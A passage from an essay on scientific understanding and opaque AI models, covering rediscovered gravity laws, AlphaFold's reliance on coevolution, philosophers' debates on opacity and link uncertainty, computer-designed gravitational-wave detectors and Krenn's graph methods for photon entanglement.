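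Three years before Vafa's experiment, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues recovered the law of gravity from a neural network in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022). They used 30 years of NASA position data for 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, their network computed the influence of each body on the other, making the two equal and opposite. It then added up the influences on each body and divided the total by an adjustable number for that body.

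This structure is Newton's second and third laws of motion, with the influences as forces and the adjustable numbers as masses. The network started without the masses or the way the force depends on them, and had to learn both in training.

Lemos and colleagues then ran symbolic regression on the part of the network that computed the forces. The program tried over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and length was the inverse-square law. The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network, whose predictions began to drift off course after several months. At first the estimated masses were wrong by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The worst estimates were for bodies such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons and barely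 affect anything else in the data.

The two experiments are compatible. Lemos and colleagues assumed from the start that bodies act on one another in pairs, that the influences add up, and that each body resists acceleration by a fixed amount, so only the form of the force remained to be found. Physicists took much of the seventeenth century to develop those three ideas. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without imposing some assumptions. Nobody would know which assumptions to build into a theory of something unfamiliar.

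Newer programs have recovered the law of gravity from other data. *NestyNet. IV. Laws Chosen by Nothing in Advance* (2026) used data on 308 asteroids and selected the inverse-square law by how well it predicted the motion of asteroids left out of the training. Its estimate of the strength of the Sun's pull was 0.06% too low. In *Data-driven Progressive Discovery of Physical Laws*, Xia and Zhang (2026) say that programs that look for the whole law in one step often return long, meaningless expressions. Their program builds a law in stages, and went from Kepler's third law to universal gravitation.

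A program that uses a language model to suggest formulas can easily find the law of gravity, because the model was trained on textbooks that contain it. *A-SR* (2026) warns that success on Feynman's equations is therefore not enough to show discovery. A newer test, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems designed to be hard to solve from memory. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports that the methods it compared on this test found the correct formula in fewer than 10% of cases.

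### Understanding as compression

A theory lets people replace a long list of observations with a short description. In *Understanding as Compression*, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld argues that understanding consists in this kind of compression. On his account, one person understands something better than another to the extent that the first can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. He measures a description's length as the length of a general hypothesis plus the length of any data the person still needs in addition to it.

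He illustrates this with a fellow student who memorized an entire logic proof for an exam. The student couldn't have continued if he had forgotten one line, whereas a logician can rebuild the proof from its main idea and a few rules. Similarly, someone who only knows which button starts a program understands little about what it predicts, because the program makes the predictions.

In a flat solar system with one planet, Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses compress the orbit equally well, since either can give a thousand positions from five numbers. Newton's law needs the sun's mass, two coordinates for the planet's starting position and two for its velocity. Kepler's ellipses need the size, shape and direction of the ellipse, the length of the year, and the planet's starting position. Newton's law is the better compression only when the data also include falling stones, tides or spacecraft.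 A network trained only on single planets orbiting their suns has little to gain by going beyond ellipses, and the transformers that Liu and colleagues gave a long record did not go beyond them.

This resembles Friedman's idea that science explains by reducing the number of independent laws. Wilkenfeld adds that people must be able to use the result. Logicians can build all of elementary logic from a single connective, the Sheffer stroke ("not both"), but hardly anyone can think in it. By Wilkenfeld's standard, a law that only a machine could use would give people no understanding, however short it was.

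A short formula can therefore remove one kind of opacity, if people know what its letters stand for. Anyone who knows a little algebra can work out from Lemos's formula what happens if the Sun's mass doubles, which they could not do from the network's parameters. But cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which is also short and whose only variable is an ordinary mass, describes only a network's mistakes. Stephen Wolfram makes a related point in *Can AI Solve Science?* about formulas that a program fitted to countries' populations and economic output. People can conclude little from such a formula unless they can connect it with something they already know.

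A correct formula may also go unexplained, as Balmer's did for 28 years. Lemos's program found Newton's law, and Leibniz's complaint that Newton had not explained gravity applies to the program's result too. Wilkenfeld accepts that really understanding gravity may require relating it to the curvature of space-time, which is far from simple. He replies that even then a physicist keeps only a simplified version in mind and works out the details when necessary. This explains how people can understand a complicated theory, but not why that theory is better than the short formula. Presumably it is better because it also correctly predicts things that Newton's law gets wrong, such as how far the Sun bends starlight. But Wilkenfeld does not say how much extra information justifies a longer description.

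Sometimes a program can supply a reason along with the formula. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models by having them experiment in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In one flat, two-dimensional world, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found that gravity weakens in proportion to distance, not its square. It explained that the lines of force spread out over a circle, whose circumference is 2πr. In three dimensions they spread over a sphere of area 4πr², which is why the square appears in Newton's law. This explanation is more useful than the formula alone because people can also use it to predict how gravity would weaken in four dimensions. However, the model missed a steady force that pushed everything north, and its explanation received 4 points out of 10.

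### Processes with no shortcut

Compression may fail even when the law is short and known. Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, applies to a row of black and white cells. If a cell and its right-hand neighbour are both white, the cell takes its left-hand neighbour's colour in the next row. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that colour. Applied repeatedly to a row with one black cell, the rule produces a growing triangle, much of which looks random.

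Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its outcome with much less work than following it step by step. He argues that such processes are common. In his view, everything that happens in nature is a computation, and so is every attempt to predict it. His Principle of Computational Equivalence holds that these computations share an upper limit on how sophisticated they can be, so neither a person nor an AI can always predict a system's behavior without working through the steps.

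When a sun has only one planet, an astronomer can calculate where the planet will be in a thousand years without calculating its path in between. For three bodies of similar mass there is generally no usable formula, so astronomers calculate the motion in small steps. Wolfram trained a neural network on many solutions of this three-body problem and then used it to produce new ones directly. It did fairly well on simple paths and badly on complicated ones, which he takes as further evidence of irreducibility.

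That evidence is weak, since a larger network or a different design might do better. The principle is a conjecture about nature, and even if it is true, we could not use it to identify which processes have no shortcut. Wolfram also holds that every irreducible process contains "pockets" of reducibility, features that we can predict with little effort. In his view, scientists have mostly worked in these pockets, and the two-body orbit is one of them.

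If he is right, part of nature's opacity does not come from human limitations. A machine with the correct law of gravity would still have to calculate the motion of three bodies step by step. It could do this much faster than a person, but like us, it could not skip the steps. De Regt's test of intelligibility is whether someone can see a theory's consequences without exact calculation. For the details of such a process, a machine would therefore do no better on this test than a physicist.

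A neural network trained on measurements that human senses can't provide might find pockets of regularity that we have no words for, and use them to make good predictions. Wolfram thinks most regularities are probably like this. The best he hopes for is that an AI will know enough about us to suggest new concepts we could learn, in an order we could manage.

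## AlphaFold and the folding of proteins

AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and is widely used by biologists. It comes closer to being an opaque theory than the networks trained on orbits do, because physicists could compare those networks with Newton's law, while biologists have no general theory of protein folding to compare with AlphaFold.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred long, made from 20 kinds. In water, the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it works on.

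### Two questions about folding

People use "the protein-folding problem" for two questions. One is what shape a chain with a given sequence of amino acids will take. The other is how the chain gets into that shape and why it settles there.

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins in a test tube and found that they could refold on their own. He concluded that a protein's shape depends only on its amino acid sequence and the solution around it, and that the chain settles into its most stable shape. In principle, a biologist could therefore predict the shape from the sequence. But Anfinsen's conclusion doesn't explain how the chain finds that shape. Suppose each of 100 amino acids can sit at three different angles to the next. The chain has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. At ten trillion shapes a second, it would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet many proteins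 fold in less than a second. Something must guide the chain, and biologists have several hypotheses about what. But Zakharova (2024) writes in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that they know of no general principle that explains how proteins fold.

Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The Nobel committee credited them with solving "a 50-year-old problem: predicting proteins' complex structures". Predicting a protein's shape does not show how the protein folds into it, so some press reports claimed more than the committee did when they announced that AlphaFold had solved the folding problem.

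### From sequence to structure

Before AlphaFold, biologists had two main ways to predict a protein's structure, according to Outeiral's *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* (2026). If they knew the structure of a related protein in which at least 25 to 30% of the amino acids were the same, they could use it as a template. This worked very well, but it was closer to copying than predicting. Otherwise they could search for the shape with the lowest energy, as Anfinsen's conclusion suggests. This rarely worked, because their energy formulas were crude and the number of possible shapes was enormous.

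In the 2010s, researchers made progress with another source of information, the evolution of related proteins. Suppose the amino acids at positions 12 and 47 touch in the folded protein. A mutation in one may weaken the protein unless a mutation in the other compensates for it. A biologist who compared the same protein in four species might then find this pattern:

| Species | Position 12 | Position 47 |
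|---|---|---|
| A | Positive charge | Negative charge |
| B | Negative charge | Positive charge |
| C | Large | Small |
| D | Small | Large |

The two positions change together, which suggests that they are close to each other in the folded protein. Biologists call this coevolution. With thousands of related sequences, they can find many such pairs and work out much of the shape from them. AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous, is extremely good at using this information. In outline, it works as follows:

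1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, and looks for known structures to use as templates.
2. A neural network repeatedly compares the sequences and refines its estimate of how each pair of amino acids is related in space.
3. Another part of the network turns these estimates into positions for the atoms.
4. The system feeds the result back through the network several times, then gives each amino acid a confidence score out of 100.

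None of these steps follows the chain as it folds. The network makes several passes over the structure, but these passes do not represent stages in a real protein's folding.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP, where teams predict protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. CASP scores each prediction from 0 to 100 by how many amino acids are close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4, and the organizers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable in accuracy to an experiment. Experimenters had determined about 170,000 structures by then, and AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million. Outeiral estimates that it now usually takes a few hours and a handful of dollars to determine a structure that might once have taken years and millions of dollars.

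Later systems also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, such as drugs. The best known, AlphaFold 3, was released in 2024. On one standard test it placed about 81% of small molecules within two ångströms (0.2 nanometres) of their true position on the protein, compared with 38% for the best earlier system.

Outeiral nevertheless thinks progress has slowed. Isomorphic Labs, the sister company of DeepMind that develops the newer systems, has raised $2.6 billion, whereas the computing needed to train AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. Isomorphic reports real gains on some of the hardest cases with its latest system, IsoDDE, but Outeiral considers it more of an "AlphaFold 3.5" than a new breakthrough. He blames the models' reliance on coevolution. He thinks they have mostly learned "protein genealogy", even though they seem to have learned the physics of molecules.

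### Wrecking the pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. To find out whether the models had learned physics, they changed proteins so that a molecule could no longer bind to them, and checked whether the predictions changed.

The researchers began with CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids in the protein's binding pocket help hold it there. The researchers tried three changes to the 11 amino acids that touch ATP. They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes nearly everything that holds ATP in place. They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, which is bulky, repels water and fills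 the pocket. They also replaced each one with an amino acid of very different size and polarity. In addition, they ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

| Change to the pocket | ATP bound in the simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All put ATP in the pocket |
| All glycine | 42% | All kept ATP in much the same position |
| All phenylalanine | 0% | All still favoured the pocket, and two kept ATP entirely inside it |
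| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | ATP stayed in the pocket |

The glycine result is weak evidence against the models, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation too. The other two changes are much stronger evidence. Some predicted structures had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

CDK2 was in the training data, so the models might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with a molecule that blocks its ATP pocket, a structure that was not in any of the models' training data. Three of the four models put the molecule in nearly the same place however the researchers altered the pocket. The fourth had failed even with the unaltered protein.

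The researchers then tried all three changes on 285 pairs of proteins and small molecules, using only AlphaFold 3. Among its high-confidence predictions, AlphaFold 3 put 78% of the molecules in the right place on the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still put 42% to 52% of them there.

The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers replaced ATP's negative charges with more and more positive ones, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually moved part of the molecule out of the pocket. In the simulation, though, a single positive charge stopped ATP from binding.

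Masters and colleagues think the models failed because they received almost the same evolutionary evidence as for the original protein, and so gave almost the same answer. CDK2 has 298 amino acids, so changing 11 of them hardly affects which related proteins and templates a database search returns. This explanation fits Outeiral's. It also fits *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, which reports that the accuracy of such models depends strongly on how closely a test case resembles their training data.

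These experiments concern where a small molecule binds, and a model could predict that poorly and still have learned something about how proteins fold. But Masters and colleagues cite other work that found AlphaFold had not learned the physics of folding either.

Some philosophers argue that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI*, ask whether this also holds for machine learning. Coevolution offers another explanation for AlphaFold's success. Nearly all natural proteins have relatives, so a system can use patterns of coevolution to predict their shapes very well without containing a true account of why they fold.

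### Sullivan and link uncertainty

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the worry that if nobody understands a model, it is hard to see how anyone could use it to understand something else. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle is link uncertainty, the lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, rather than opacity.

Her first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Two kinds of coins on a checkerboard represent two groups of people. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. After many moves the board is segregated, although no coin has to move just because it is in a minority. People can learn from the model without knowing where each coin went or which programming language the simulation used.

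At first, Schelling's model showed only how segregation could arise, which philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. To explain why real cities are segregated, researchers also needed evidence that people move house for the reason the model assumes. Limited evidence came years later, from studies of people rather than further study of the model.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

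- **Skin cancer.** One network identifies melanoma from photographs. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is related to cancer, so the link is strong.
- **Disease.** Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of diseases from medical records. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that it partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so the link is weaker.
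- **Sexual orientation.** A third guessed which of two people was gay from five photographs of each, and was right 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. Its developers thought this supported a theory about hormones before birth. But the photographs came from dating sites, and the network also used grooming and the way people posed, so it provides hardly any evidence about hormones.

The networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that opacity cannot explain why doctors learn more from the first than anyone learns from the third. In later work, Sullivan calls opacity "largely an external problem" of connecting a model to its target.

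The philosophers Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept that the link matters but deny that this makes opacity harmless. A climate scientist can ignore how a program computes factorials because they already know what a factorial is. Nobody has that kind of knowledge of the function a neural network computes. Even for 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits, there are about 10²³⁶ possible inputs, and people have labelled only a tiny fraction of them.

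Sullivan anticipates this objection and argues that users know enough about a network from how its developers trained and tested it, and from tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. A map might show, for example, that a network distinguishes wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Räz and Beisbart point out that each map covers only one image. Some methods produce similar maps even with the network's parameters scrambled.

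Their main objection is that Sullivan's conclusion depends on what counts as understanding. They agree that an opaque network can give some understanding of a subject by suggesting hypotheses or revealing correlations. But to explain why something happens, scientists need to know that the network succeeds for the right reasons. One well-known network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. The pattern was real, but it existed because hospitals gave those patients more intensive care. Sending them home based on the network's predictions would have put them in danger.

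Sullivan could call this a case of link uncertainty. Räz and Beisbart reply that link uncertainty and opacity are not separate problems, because finding out which features a network uses is part of understanding the network. The experiments on CDK2 support both sides. Masters and colleagues found that the link was weak by changing the inputs, without examining the models' parameters. But they could explain the failure only because they knew how the models use related sequences.

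Jensen (2026) argues in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* that Sullivan has misidentified what is missing. A trained network has a strong empirical connection to its subject, because it has found real dependencies in data. But scientists don't know what causes those dependencies, a gap Jensen calls mechanism uncertainty. On this view, a network resembles Balmer's formula before Bohr explained it. AlphaFold fits this description well. Nobody doubts that a protein's sequence and shape are related, and CASP showed that AlphaFold captures the relation for natural proteins, but how the sequence produces the shape is still unknown.

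### How a network learns and what it learns

Florian Boge distinguishes two dimensions of opacity in neural networks. The first concerns how a network learns, or how training adjusts its parameters. The second concerns what it has learned, or which features of the data make its predictions succeed. Researchers can reduce one without the other. For example, a mathematician might explain why training works in general without finding out which features a particular network uses to recognize a protein.

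Boge thinks computer simulations share only the first kind of opacity. To simulate the weather, programmers start with ideas about air, heat and water. The calculation may be too long to follow, but they know what its quantities represent. A neural network starts from data, so it may succeed by using a feature nobody has a concept for, and scientists may then make a discovery they cannot explain.

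One of his examples is the first version of AlphaFold. Its developers measured which parts of the input most affected the predicted distances between amino acids. They concluded that the network was using information about the coils and sheets that form within a protein, which is not obvious in the raw sequence. Biologists had known about coils and sheets since the 1950s, so they could recognize what the network had found. They also had the concept of coevolution before AlphaFold. The network is therefore less opaque in Boge's second sense than its size suggests, though nobody knows how much of its success depends on things that biologists have no name for.

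### When a model only makes suggestions

Eamon Duede thinks philosophers worry too much about opacity because they neglect how scientists use neural networks. He distinguishes how someone arrives at an idea from how they justify it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to understand the dream if an experiment confirms the idea. Similarly, opacity does no harm when scientists use a network only to generate ideas that they then test independently.

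In drug discovery, researchers often use a predicted structure to choose promising molecules, then test them in the laboratory. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* describes studies in which AlphaFold 2's structures led to about as many new binding molecules as experimental structures did, and the molecules were of about the same quality. If a predicted structure is wrong, the researchers waste some time, but they do not end up believing in a drug that doesn't work.

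But they test the drug, not the structure. Zakharova notes that most scientists take AlphaFold's structures at face value, because checking each one by experiment would defeat the purpose of using it. Duede's argument therefore justifies their confidence in the drug but not in the predicted structure.

Zakharova asks whether such a structure counts as scientific knowledge. She finds three claims plausible, but they cannot all be true:

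- AlphaFold can produce scientific knowledge.
- An untested prediction is scientific knowledge only if it follows from a theory, law or mechanism that is itself scientific knowledge.
- Something that no human can access cannot be scientific knowledge.

She rejects the last claim because she thinks AlphaFold may contain a principle of folding that belongs to scientific knowledge although no person knows it. The tests on CDK2 make this hard to accept, because they give little sign of such a principle. It seems simpler to reject the second claim. Biologists have good reason to trust a prediction for a natural protein with many known relatives, since they know why coevolution reveals which amino acids are close together and how well AlphaFold has predicted similar proteins. That may be enough for them to know the protein's shape, even if it gives them no theory of folding.

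### Explaining the network afterwards

Suppose researchers had a perfect method for finding out what AlphaFold does. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that this would still not tell them how proteins fold. They represent the situation as a chain:

f ← h ← g

Here f is the phenomenon, h is the trained model, and g is a post-hoc explanation of the model, such as a saliency map. Each arrow means that one thing approximates another. The model is reliable if its predictions match what happens, and the explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the model. Neither property shows whether the model reaches its answers in the way that nature produces the outcome. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as an experiment or an established theory. Making the model more reliable or the explanation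 more faithful would not supply it, even if the explanation were a complete map of the network's circuits.

A faithful explanation of AlphaFold's predictions would include the model's heavy reliance on mutations in related proteins. But the sequences of related proteins in other species play no part when a protein folds in a test tube. It would therefore be wrong to read the explanation as an account of folding, even though AlphaFold is reliable and the explanation describes it correctly.

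Oh and Jin think post-hoc explanations can suggest hypotheses about a phenomenon if scientists can connect them with other evidence. Oh (2024) had been more optimistic in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, arguing that such methods can produce justified scientific knowledge within limits set by empirical tests. Oh and Jin agree that the tests are essential, but they are clearer that an explanation of the model cannot replace them.

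*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarizes Helen Meskhidze's counterexample from cosmology to the idea that opaque models cannot provide understanding. Cosmologists use machine learning alongside simulations of how gravity gathers matter into galaxies and larger structures. Meskhidze argues that they can gain understanding from the opaque models because they already understand the physical features that matter, which the simulations contain. Her example refutes the claim that opacity always prevents understanding, but it does not refute Oh and Jin, because the cosmologists already know the physics and do not have to extract it from the network.

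### What biologists understand through AlphaFold

Biologists use AlphaFold in much the same way when they explain what a protein does. From an enzyme's shape, they can see that a drug blocks its pocket, or that a mutation has put a bulky amino acid where the enzyme's target should fit. They understand these explanations because they understand charge, size and chemical bonds. AlphaFold supplies the shape, and its opacity matters little as long as the shape is right.

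Researchers have also learned that related sequences contain enough information to predict the shapes of most natural proteins, which few people expected to be possible so soon. This discovery is partly about proteins, since it shows how strongly a protein's shape constrains its evolution, though Räz and Beisbart would say it is only about prediction.

AlphaFold is much less useful for understanding how proteins fold. Boge and de Regt observe that neural networks seem to fail de Regt's criterion for understanding a phenomenon, because the networks' predictions do not come from a theory that scientists can use. A biologist cannot learn from AlphaFold which part of a chain folds first, or what stops the chain from getting stuck halfway.

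AlphaFold's users also cannot use it to find out what would happen under different conditions, which Woodward's account of explanation requires. Anfinsen held that a protein's shape depends on the solution as well as the sequence, but AlphaFold does not account for temperature or acidity. Boiling an egg turns the white solid because its proteins unfold and tangle together, yet AlphaFold predicts the same folded shapes for a boiled egg as for a raw one.

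## Gravitational-wave detectors designed by a computer

*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023), which Physical Review X published in 2025, presents designs made of lasers, mirrors and other parts that physicists have used for decades. Physicists can read these designs, whereas nobody can read a theory of protein folding from AlphaFold's parameters. Anyone with the right software can also calculate how well the designs would perform. Yet Mario Krenn, whose group also developed Theseus, says the team could not work out why they perform so well.

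### How an interferometer detects a gravitational wave

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time from events such as the collision of two black holes. A passing wave stretches space in one direction and squeezes it in another direction at right angles to the first. The American observatory LIGO looks for this with two L-shaped interferometers, whose arms are four kilometres long. Each works as follows:

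1. A partly reflecting mirror at the corner of the L, the beam splitter, sends half of a laser beam down each arm.
2. Mirrors at the far ends send the two beams back to the corner, where they combine.
3. While the arms match, the crests of one beam meet the troughs of the other at the output, and the output stays dark.
4. A gravitational wave makes one arm longer than the other, so the beams no longer cancel and some light gets through.

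If the arms differ in length by ΔL and the light has wavelength λ, the share of the light that reaches the output is

sin²(2πΔL/λ)

LIGO's infrared light has a wavelength of 1,064 nanometres, so a difference in arm length of 266 nanometres would send all of it to the output. A typical gravitational wave changes the difference by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, or 1/400 of the width of a proton.

LIGO therefore uses extra mirrors to strengthen the signal. One in each arm bounces the light back and forth about 300 times, which gives a four-kilometre arm the effect of a 1,200-kilometre one, according to *Generative Optical Design*, a web page from Rana Adhikari's Caltech Experimental Gravity laboratory. Another mirror sends unused laser light back into the interferometer, and one at the output adjusts which frequencies the detector picks up best.

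The light also produces noise. Photons arrive at random, which blurs the measurement, and they push the mirrors about as they bounce off. A stronger laser reduces the blur but pushes the mirrors harder. Some layouts make these two kinds of noise partly cancel, so rearranging the same parts can make a detector more sensitive.

### A search through millions of layouts

Ten mirrors and beam splitters can be arranged in more than 100 million ways, and each part has its own settings, such as how much light it reflects. Because nobody could test all of these designs one by one, Krenn and colleagues built a virtual grid in which every cell contains a beam splitter surrounded by four mirrors. Light enters the grid from three sides and leaves through a detector on the fourth.

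A mirror set to reflect nothing has the same effect as no mirror, so a program can turn one layout into another by gradually adjusting the settings, without choosing parts from a list. A grid of three cells by three has up to 187 settings, and a grid of five by five has 463. One combination of settings gives Voyager, a proposed upgrade of LIGO.

The team's program, Urania, is a search method, not a neural network. It works in this way:

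1. It starts with thousands of grids, many of them with random settings.
2. A simulator calculates each design's sensitivity at 100 frequencies. The score includes penalties for sending too much laser power through a mirror or into the detector.
3. The program changes the settings in whatever direction improves the score, until it finds no further improvement.
4. Better designs replace the ones they came from, and the program returns to good designs more often than to bad ones.
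5. Meanwhile, it removes parts that have no effect on the sensitivity.

When the simulator checked fewer frequencies, the program produced useless designs that were very sensitive only at those frequencies. The full search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time.

For comparison, the team also optimised Voyager's 50-plus settings separately for each frequency range. A design that beats this version of Voyager must have a better layout, not just better settings.

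| Target | Frequencies (Hz) | Designs that beat Voyager | Largest gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many kinds of source | 20–5,000 | 7 | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the first stars | 10–30 | 10 | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 | 3 | 4.0 times |
| Neutron stars after they merge | 800–3,000 | 39 | 5.3 times |

These counts add up to 59, although the paper elsewhere gives the total as 50. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same event twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume of space. The best design for merged neutron stars is on average 4.1 times as sensitive as Voyager, so it could observe nearly 70 times as many. The best supernova design is on average 1.6 times as sensitive and could observe about four times as many supernovae.

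These gains exist only in simulations, which account for noise from the light and the laser, but heat also creates noise by making mirror coatings vibrate. This noise was too high in some of the simplified designs, so the team had to redesign them with longer cavities, the spaces where light bounces between facing mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity says the program does not yet include ground shaking or movement in the mirrors' suspensions. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Adhikari gives a more modest figure for LIGO itself, estimating that it would have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its builders had had the program's ideas.

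### What the designers worked out

Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that the program's first designs looked like "alien things". The team made the output easier to interpret, but he would still have called the resulting design ridiculous if a student had proposed it. The team then simplified three of the best designs by hand and tried to find out what each part did.

Most of the examined designs have lasers at the far ends of the arms instead of one laser in front of the corner. If the two lasers are exactly out of step, their light leaves the corner in two directions with opposite signs, while the signal from a gravitational wave has the same sign in both directions. A mirror across one exit then makes the laser light cancel and the signals add at the other exit. This arrangement also works with weaker lasers. One design uses two 36-watt lasers, whereas Voyager needs a 152-watt laser.

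The supernova design contains a 17-metre cavity whose mirrors weigh only ten grams, so light can easily move them. To find out what the cavity did, the team made all the mirrors infinitely heavy in the simulation. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, but the noise fell only a little. The moving mirrors therefore amplify the signal far more than the noise. On Woodward's account, an explanation must provide this kind of "what if" information.

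Another design sends the light around a three-kilometre ring before it reaches the detector. Quanta Magazine reports that Adhikari's team took months to realise that the ring was probably reducing quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried. The design for detecting merged neutron stars was the least intuitive of the three that the team simplified, and the simpler version was half as sensitive.

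In 2023, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari wrote that they could explain the principles behind the designs they had simplified. Krenn and Champion, however, write that after half a year of analysis the team had not found "the underlying big picture", and that although anyone can calculate how the designs perform, "we failed to understand why they worked". They suggest building AI systems that could teach people such ideas. In 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, also reported that many of the program's tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers.

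The two accounts are compatible if the team knows what many of the parts do but not why the whole arrangement works so well. Even the explanations of single designs seem unsettled. The paper attributes the success of the broadband design, which is meant for many kinds of source, to a filter cavity and the pressure of light on the mirrors. Caltech Experimental Gravity attributes it to an internal arrangement that widens the range of frequencies the detector can pick up. Both explanations may be right, but neither the paper nor Caltech Experimental Gravity connects them.

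### Entanglement drawn as a graph

Krenn had faced a similar puzzle in 2016, when he was working in Vienna on entangled photons, which share a single quantum state. He had written a program, MELVIN, that combined standard optical parts at random and calculated the result. He gave it two crystals, each producing a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, so each photon could have any of three values. He expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions from the two pairs together. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports that the program ran for about 50,000 processor hours. One of its solutions had much higher entanglement than Krenn expected, and he first assumed the program had a bug, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

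He eventually realised that the solution was equivalent to several crystals whose photons travelled along the same paths. Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had used two crystals in this way in 1991, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon came from. Extending the idea to more complex entanglement was new, and Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues turned it into a general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016; journal version 2017).

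A drawing shows how the method works. Mark four dots for four photon paths, a, b, c and d, each leading to a detector. For each crystal, draw a line between the two paths that its photons take:

- Two crystals produce horizontally polarised pairs (H). One joins a to c, and the other joins b to d.
- Two crystals produce vertically polarised pairs (V). One joins a to b, and the other joins c to d.

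The four lines form a square whose sides are alternately H and V. Suppose two crystals each produce a pair and all four detectors click. The two lines must then touch every corner once, so they must be opposite sides of the square. Neighbouring sides would put two photons on one path and none on another. The photons are therefore either all horizontal or all vertical. Nothing reveals which two crystals produced them, so quantum mechanics combines the two possibilities in one entangled state:

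(HHHH + VVVV)/√2

No single crystal in this arrangement produces entangled photons. The entanglement comes from the overlapping paths.

Anyone who understands the drawing can extend it. Six photons need a hexagon with alternating sides. With four photons, the two diagonals of the square give each photon a third possible value. A fourth value is impossible because every pair of corners is already joined.

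Physicists have since used the method widely. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) demonstrated it in the laboratory, and *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (2025) extended it to complex entanglement between photons that have never interacted. A review article, *Colloquium* (2026), treats it as one of several established ways to create entanglement.

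### How Theseus makes an idea visible

MELVIN's solutions were lists of optical parts, which could take weeks to interpret. Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020) introduced Theseus, which searches among graphs like the square, in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*. Theseus starts with every possible line, adjusts the strength of each one, and removes lines one at a time as long as the result remains good enough. In one test it found a design for a quantum logic gate in a second of processor time, while an earlier search for such a gate had taken 150,000 hours.

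One of Theseus's solutions entangles six photons, each with three possible values. The aim was to combine three outcomes, with all six photons having the same value in each. Physicists had already used graphs to show that an unwanted fourth outcome always appears. Theseus started with a graph of 135 lines and found a way to make this outcome as rare as desired.

The solution is equivalent to a triangular prism, with two triangles joined by three upright edges. Each of the six corners represents a photon path, and each of the nine edges represents a crystal. Each value has three edges, which are one upright edge and the side of each triangle that it doesn't touch. Together these edges touch every corner once, so all six detectors click and all six photons have the same value. But the three upright edges also touch every corner once, and each has a different value, so all six detectors can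 also click when the photons' values don't match.

Theseus's solution is to weaken the three upright crystals. Suppose their strength, or amplitude, is half that of the other crystals:

| Outcome | Weak crystals involved | Amplitude | Relative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three wanted outcomes | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The unwanted outcome | 3 | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 | 1/64 |

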